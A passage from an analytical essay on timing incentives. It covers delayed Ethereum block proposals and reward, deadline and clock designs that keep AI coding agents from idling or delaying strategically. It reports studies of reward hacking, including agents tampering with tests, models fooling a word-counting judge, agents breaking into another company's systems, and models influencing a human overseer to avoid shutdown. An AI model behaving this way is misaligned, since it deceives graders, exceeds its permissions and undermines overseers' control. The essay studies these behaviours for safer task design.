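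The scheme would do less for Ethereum than for the networks it was designed for. Ethereum's slots last 12 seconds however quickly a block arrives, so prompt proposals would reduce the number of missed votes but wouldn't make rewards come faster.

### Giving each proposer a rival

Rasheed and colleagues suggest changing the rules of the game instead of the size of the reward. In their system, 2-Prop, two validators propose blocks in each slot. Voters can approve both and also report which arrived first. If both blocks get enough votes, the protocol picks one at random and divides that block's value between the proposers according to how many voters received each proposer's block first.

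Suppose 60% of voters receive Ann's block before Bob's. Ann gets 60% of the value whichever block is picked. If she waits for a more valuable block, she loses part of her share to Bob, and her better block is picked only half the time. With an even split, she would expect to keep a quarter of any value she added by waiting. This restores some of the pressure to act early that players face in a pre-emption game.

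Rasheed and colleagues proved that when two proposers have equally good connections, neither gains by delaying if the other doesn't. They also calculated the equilibria of 75 games between proposers with unequal connections. The slower proposer never delayed, and the faster one did so only when its rival's block would typically take about 4 seconds to reach voters, which left the faster one with almost no competition.

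These calculations are conservative in one respect, because they assume that a block doubles in value over four seconds, although the measured growth of 3% per second adds only 12%. The model also leaves out the fixed block reward on the grounds that delay doesn't change it, but this is a mistake because a proposer whose block is rejected loses that reward too. With the 2023 figures, leaving it out raises the acceptable risk for the first second of delay from 7.3% to 11.9%. The omission makes the incentive to delay look too large, so correcting it should strengthen the conclusion.

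Collusion is a more serious problem. An operator with 30% of the validators would supply both proposers in about 9% of slots and could delay in those slots as before. Rasheed and colleagues also assume that voters honestly report the order in which blocks arrive. An operator could instruct its voters to report that its own block arrived first, and the voting record on Kiln's dropped blocks is a reason to take this possibility seriously. 2-Prop is a promising design, but it has been analyzed only on paper, so there is not yet evidence of how operators would respond to it.

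### What has changed on Ethereum

Ethereum blocks can now carry blobs, large packets of data that take longer to spread through the network. ethPandaOps found that late blocks lose more votes when they carry more blobs. A profit-seeking proposer should therefore release a block with many blobs earlier, or leave the blobs out and wait. Schwarz-Schilling and Neuder predicted in 2023 that proposers would leave blobs out and wait. The Fusaka upgrade and two later adjustments changed how many blobs a block can carry, so risk estimates from 2023 may no longer apply.

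Schwarz-Schilling and Neuder also suggested that relays could refuse to serve proposers once the slot begins, at 0 seconds. *Empirical analysis of the impact of block delays on the consensus layer* objected that this would make some honest but slow validators miss their blocks. It also found that large deliberate delays reduced the next block's voting rewards only slightly more than accidental delays did. Rasheed and colleagues added that a strict relay would lose business to a more permissive one.

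The Glamsterdam upgrade, a larger change, is designed to move the builders' auction into Ethereum's protocol and replace today's relays. The site beaconcha.in expects this to change timing games significantly. The relays' cut-off times would no longer apply, so a forecaster would need to remeasure the gain from waiting and the latest time a block is accepted.

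## Changing a time-limited task so that delay does not pay

Rewarding fast blocks is one way to make delay unprofitable. The designer of a task for an AI agent usually has more options, because they can set the rewards, the clock, the time limit and the ways a run can end.

Suppose a coding agent has six blocks of time to fix a bug. Its patch has a 40% chance of being correct now, and 52%, 58% and 60% after one, two and three more blocks of work. Work after that doesn't help. A correct submission scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a run without a submission 0. The table shows the expected score for submitting at each point, with no penalty for time used and with two possible penalties.

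| Blocks of work | Chance of being correct | Free time | 0.05 per block | 0.15 per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

If there is no penalty for using time, the agent should work for three blocks and then submit. It neither gains nor loses by holding the finished patch until the limit, so the model doesn't rule out three blocks of idling.

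### Lowering the expiry payoff

The expiry payoff has more effect on whether the agent submits than on when it submits. If the payoff falls from 0 to −1, the agent still submits after three blocks. But if the grader had given 0.3 to an unfinished run, perhaps as partial credit for leaving the old tests intact, the agent would have let time run out. Any expiry payoff below 0.20 would prevent this.

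The drawback of penalizing expiry is that worse attempts become worth submitting. The three-outcome rule implies that an agent facing an expiry payoff of −1 should submit any patch that has some chance of being right. That is a bad result if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch. The penalty also gives an agent with no honest solution more reason to fake one.

### Charging for time

A charge of 0.05 per block makes the agent submit after two blocks, which lowers its accuracy from 60% to 58%. A charge of 0.15 makes it submit after one block, with 52% accuracy. The third block of work raises the expected score by 0.04, so a charge of 0.01 would end the idling without reducing accuracy. But the value of the last useful block differs from task to task, so a charge that suits one task will make the agent submit too early on another.

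With a charge of 0.15 per block, every submission has a negative expected score. The agent still submits after one block if its only alternative is to incur the charge for all six. If it can close the session immediately for a score of 0, it should do that. When this option is available, any charge above 0.08 makes the agent abandon the task.

This problem also occurs in imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias. When every step has a negative reward, the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can, even if that means leaving its task unfinished. One remedy is to learn a separate reward for the final state, but this may not help when an episode can end in several ways.

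*DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tests for the bias. The agent can move between two states until time runs out or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always ends the episode early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version, so a designer who ran only the −1 version would think it had learned the task.

Discounting also penalizes delay. *ProCredit* (2026) calls its effect on language-model agents a length tax, because an extra turn that changes nothing still delays every later reward. In its experiments, discounting shortened runs at all three levels of task difficulty. The coding agent would skip the third block only if its discount factor were below 0.8 per block, and the second only if it were below 0.25. Unlike a fixed penalty, discounting can't turn a positive expected score negative, so it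 doesn't push the agent to abandon the task. However, it still makes failing late better for the agent than failing early.

A designer who doesn't know how heavily to penalize delay can leave that choice until after training. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a small separate component to decide when the model has reasoned enough. The component takes the discount factor as an input and trains on a range of values, so the operator can make it stop the reasoning sooner or later without retraining it.

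### Paying for an early finish or an honest report

A bonus of 0.15 for each unused block affects timing as a charge of 0.15 does, but it also raises the score of every early submission, including bad ones. An immediate submission with a 10% chance of being right would score −0.8 on average plus a bonus of 0.9, which is better than not submitting. Giving the bonus only for correct patches avoids this but has a weaker effect on timing, because the bonus must exceed about 0.08 per block before the agent skips the third block.

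The designer can also reward the agent for reporting that it can't fix the bug. If there is no time penalty, a reward above 0.20 would make the agent give up immediately on a task that it could solve 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05 per block, that threshold falls to 0.06. A safer scheme gives 0 for an honest report and −1 for letting time run out without submitting or reporting anything. The agent then works on the solvable bug, for an expected score of 0.20. If the task is broken and an honest attempt has only a 5% chance of success, the agent reports the problem, because submitting would score −0.90 on average.

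Cheating undermines this scheme. If the agent can fool the grader 70% of the time by tampering with the tests, cheating has an expected reward of 0.40. Offering a reward large enough to match that would also make the agent give up on solvable tasks.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe an OpenAI method that avoids the conflict by separating the two rewards. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that the grader rewards only for honesty, and the confession doesn't change the reward for the main answer. They argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward, because a model that has cheated can simply show how it did it.

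They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. Models learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts next to their sentences, and the judge got worse at spotting violations in the main answers. The same judge graded the confessions, but the confessions' accuracy in those cases rose to nearly 100%.

But the method reveals cheating after the fact and doesn't remove the reward for it. Confessions were also less reliable when a model failed because it was confused, so an agent that wrongly believes it has finished may not confess.

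The option to report a problem can reduce cheating even without a payment. Gomez (2026) tested eight models on nine programming problems with faulty tests in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Some runs included a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some a written policy against cheating, some both, and some neither. Across 360 runs per condition, models cheated in 23.6% of runs with neither, 15.0% with the tool, 9.7% with the policy and 5.3% with both. With both, only the two Gemini models cheated.

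Models didn't seem to report faults as a way of giving up. They solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported faults in more than half its runs with both measures, and those runs lasted longer than its others. However, these results come from only nine problems, and the rate of cheating with neither measure ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across them.

Gomez also describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents faced impossible security tasks, looked for workarounds and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes and proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Such a reward needs a safeguard, because if it is too large, agents could gain by giving up on tasks they could complete. *AgentAbstain* (2026) suggests one by pairing tasks and scoring an agent jointly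 on acting and holding back when it should, so an agent that always gives up can't do well.

### Showing or hiding the clock

Suppose the coding agent's limit is one block in half its runs and three in the other half. If it can see the limit, it submits just in time and produces a correct patch in 56% of runs. If it can't see the limit and expiry scores 0, its best plan is to work for three blocks. Half the runs then expire before it submits, and only 30% of all runs produce a correct patch. If expiry scores −1 instead, its best plan is to submit after one block, which produces a correct patch in 52% of runs. Hiding the limit can therefore cause either missed deadlines or rushed work, depending on the score for expiry.

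The argument for hiding the remaining time is that an agent can't time a last-minute move, such as the Hopper's dive, if it doesn't know when the task will end. This works only if the agent can't estimate the time another way, such as by counting its steps. Pardo and colleagues note that designers often give agents a memory or several past observations to fill gaps in their information, which would make counting possible.

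Showing the agent how much time remains is usually better when the limit is a real part of the task, as it was for the negotiating agents. When the limit exists only in training, partial-episode bootstrapping is a more direct remedy than hiding the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues say this correction also works for other interruptions, such as stopping a training run once the agent reaches a state it already knows well.

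One option in between is to alter the agent's clock, which made DeepNash play Stratego as if a draw were closer than it was. Altering the clock would be harder with a coding agent that can check the real time.

### Ending the run at random

A random ending removes the known last step and acts like discounting, as in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Suppose a run ends with probability q after each step and pays nothing if it ends before the agent acts. The run is still going after k steps with probability (1 − q)^k, so a reward r available at that point is worth

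(1 − q)^k r.

Ending a run with probability q at each step gives the reward exactly the same weight as a discount factor of 1 − q. If the designer also discounts by γ, the combined factor is γ(1 − q). *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses this equivalence in a proof. The average run lasts 1/q steps, or 20 if q is 5%. At that rate, an agent that has survived 100 steps can still expect another 20.

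If the ending has an expiry payoff of N, and submitting after k steps has an expected score of S_k, the plan to submit then is worth

N + (1 − q)^k (S_k − N).

A random ending gives the coding agent a much stronger incentive to submit early when expiry is penalized. When expiry scores 0, the agent works for all three blocks unless the chance of ending is above 20% per block. When expiry scores −1, it submits after two blocks if the chance is 5%, after one if it is 15%, and immediately if it is 25%.

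Ending runs at random also wastes work. With a 5% chance of ending at each block, about 10% of runs end before the agent submits, and only 52% of all runs produce a correct patch. A penalty of 0.05 per block leads to the same timing, and 58% of runs produce a correct patch.

Removing the fixed last step can even make an agent never act, rather than act late. In the Last Moment task, a jump earns 1 but brings a penalty of 1 on each later step, so an undiscounted agent should jump on the last step. If each step instead has a 5% chance of being the last, a jump would bring 19 penalties on average, so the agent should never jump.

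The agent also has to take the chance of ending into account, which GPT-4o mini apparently did not do in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments.

### Lengthening or shortening the deadline

Cutting the coding agent's limit from six blocks to three removes the idle time without reducing accuracy, and any limit longer than three blocks only adds idle time. Accuracy falls to 58% with a limit of two blocks and 52% with one. If the agent has no time for further work and expiry scores 0, it should not submit.

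Choosing a deadline is harder when two agents have to agree. If the deadline is too short, both may simply wait for it, as in the example of the broken test. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) also show in *Optimal deadlines for agreements* that some delay can be worthwhile because it reveals what the players know.

In one version, two coding agents must choose between their designs. Each agent gets 2 more from a good design than from a weak one, and an extra 1 if they adopt its own. Each knows whether its own design is good, and at most one design is good. Each agent loses 0.1 for every minute they wait. If they reach the deadline, a coin flip decides which design they adopt.

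An agent with a good design never gives in. An agent with a weak one would be glad to adopt a good rival design, but its rival's design may be weak too. Let b be its belief that both are weak, β the extra benefit from winning, and κ the cost of waiting. In the equilibrium that Damiano and colleagues derive, an agent with a weak design first gives in at the rate

κ / (βb).

Each minute the rival holds out is evidence that its design is good, so the belief b falls and the concession rate rises. In an ordinary war of attrition between equals, the rate stays constant and the delay is pure waste.

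As the deadline approaches, concessions stop because a coin flip is better than giving in. What happens at the deadline depends on b. If Δ is the difference in quality between a good and a weak design, the critical belief is

b* = (Δ − β) / Δ,

which is 0.5 here. Above b*, neither agent gives in and the coin decides, an outcome that Damiano and colleagues call deadlock. Below it, an agent with a weak design stalls and then gives in at the last moment. A longer deadline helps in a deadlock, because it allows more time for gradual concessions, but only adds delay when the agents are stalling.

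The best deadline is the shortest one after which an agent with a weak design is certain to give in. If b starts at b₀, its length is

(β/κ) × [ b*/2 + ln((1 − b*) / (1 − b₀)) ].

When b₀ is 0.6, this comes to 4.7 minutes, with 2.2 minutes of gradual concessions followed by 2.5 minutes of silence. If b₀ is 0.5 or less, no delay is needed because an agent with a weak design gives in at once. I calculate from their payoff formulas, counting a weak design as worth 0, that an immediate coin flip becomes best again when b₀ is above about 0.75.

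In this example, a deadline that is too short does more harm than one that is too long. Each agent can expect a payoff of 1.07 from an immediate coin flip, 0.97 with a one-minute deadline, 1.33 with the best deadline and 1.32 with no deadline. Almost all the benefit comes from giving the agents enough time, so a designer who is unsure of b₀ should err towards a longer deadline.

Lowering the payoff at expiry helps here too. If each agent also loses 0.2 when they fail to agree by the deadline, the silence shortens from 2.5 minutes to 1.5, and the best deadline shortens from 4.7 minutes to 3.7.

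A random ending can't replace the fixed deadline, because without a known final moment there is no last-minute concession. Damiano and colleagues prove that if the negotiation can break off at a constant rate, the best rate is either zero, which means no deadline, or infinite, which means flipping the coin at once. They didn't study rates that change over time, but they expect that a jump in the rate at a particular moment could restore some of the deadline's effect.

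The result requires both sides to commit to the deadline. Once the silence begins, both would rather skip to the end, and if they expected to do so, they would behave differently from the start. A harness that enforces the limit can provide this commitment more easily than two human negotiators can.

### Comparing only episodes of equal length

Some agents can change the limit themselves, for example by asking for more time or preventing a shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method that removes the reward for doing so. The method is meant to produce agents that prefer better results among episodes of the same length but have no preference between episodes of different lengths.

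They trained agents on small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays the end of the episode. The agent plays the same grid many times without being able to tell one run from another. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run earn the same reward before the first factor is applied. That factor reduces the reward for repeating a length. In it, λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. If λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row, its next reward is multiplied by 0.81 for another long run and by 1.23 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose each length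 at random with equal probability and collect as much as possible in that run. Thornley and colleagues prove this for any series of more than one run.

Suppose the coding agent has one block by default and can request two more. With an ordinary reward, it learns to request them every time, because the extra blocks raise its accuracy from 52% to 60%. Under the equal-length method, it would request them half the time and be right in 56% of runs. Its accuracy would be four percentage points lower than with the ordinary reward, but it would have no reason to pressure anyone for an extension.

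The method is much less suitable if the episode ends when the agent submits. An agent that could submit after any number of blocks from zero to six would learn to use all seven lengths equally often, and in three runs out of seven it would continue past the last useful block. The method removes a preference for long episodes without creating one for short ones. Thornley and colleagues deliberately avoid creating a preference for short episodes, because an agent that wanted to be shut down might misbehave to make that happen. A designer can still use discounting to reward earlier work within episodes of the same length.

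*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on larger neural networks and on grids the agents had not seen in training. It measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the episode length it chose. Agents trained with the method scored 0.74, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for two kinds of ordinary agent. The randomness of their choice of length averaged about 0.75, where an even split between two lengths scores 1, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The small language model Llama-3.2-3B, trained on written versions of the grids, chose the long episode in 436 of 1,000 tests and the short one in 564, and took the best available coin each time.

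The usefulness score doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing a short episode, a limitation that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also points out. For example, the coding agent would get the maximum usefulness score with 52% accuracy after one block.

The evidence that the method reduces resistance to shutdown is weak. Cullen and colleagues gave their language models 100 scenarios in which influencing a human overseer would bring more reward overall but less for a given episode length. Ordinary models influenced the overseer in 91% of cases, and models trained with the method did so in 47%. The drop is large, but an agent that fitted the theory should have left the overseer alone every time, and 47% could just mean that the models had learned to choose at random.

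The method also depends on the agent not remembering its previous runs, which would be hard to guarantee for a language-model agent that keeps notes between sessions.

### A test before deployment

A designer can check for harmful delay by keeping the task the same and changing the time limit and the expiry payoff separately. For the coding agent, suitable values would be limits of 3, 6 and 12 blocks and expiry payoffs of 0.1 and 0.3. The agent's best submission is worth 0.20, so if it responds to payoffs, it should submit when expiry yields 0.1 and let time run out when expiry yields 0.3. The designer should run every combination many times in fresh sessions.

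Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied the requested time in this way but not the payoffs. They used the same hidden cutoff for every version of a task, which is worth copying. The designer can score a run as expired at its stated limit but leave the session open until the cutoff. An agent that submits shortly after the limit probably misjudged the time, while one that never submits probably missed the limit for another reason.

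For each run, evaluators need to record when the agent submitted and what it reported about its progress, and save a copy of its code after every block. Grading the copies later with hidden tests shows whether the late work changed the result.

| Observation | Strategic delay | Poor time tracking | No useful work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry payoff rises, limit unchanged | Submits much less often | Little change | Little change |
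| Limit rises, expiry payoff unchanged | Holds a finished patch until the new limit | Misses fewer deadlines, but by chance | Finishes at the same point, then stops, idles or rechecks |
| Late work | Rarely changes the result | May still improve it | Doesn't change the result |
| Progress reports | May not mention that the patch is ready | Give the wrong time remaining | Say early that the work is done |
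| Designer adds a visible clock | Little change | Misses fewer deadlines | Little change |
| Designer adds worthwhile work | Still waits if waiting pays | Still misjudges the time | Idles less |

If an agent's delay changes when the expiry payoff changes, that is the best evidence of strategic delay, because neither of the other causes would produce that change. An agent that stays silent after finishing a patch is weaker evidence, since it may only be rechecking its work.

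If an agent is trained on the task, researchers have to train a separate version for each expiry payoff they want to test. With a general-purpose language model, they can state the payoffs in the prompt, but they are then measuring how the model responds to stated payoffs, which may differ from how it responds to whatever its training rewarded.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the change the designer wants to detect. A switch from nearly always submitting to nearly never submitting would be obvious in a few dozen runs. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 52% takes about 600 runs per setting, and a fall from 60% to 58% takes about 9,500. The saved copies reduce these numbers because the designer can compare the same run at different points.

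The test should also include a broken version of the task, and the agent should be able to end either version by reporting a fault. An agent that reports the fault in the broken version and fixes the bug in the working one is using the reporting option properly. If it reports a fault in both, the reward for reporting is probably too high or the time penalty too large.
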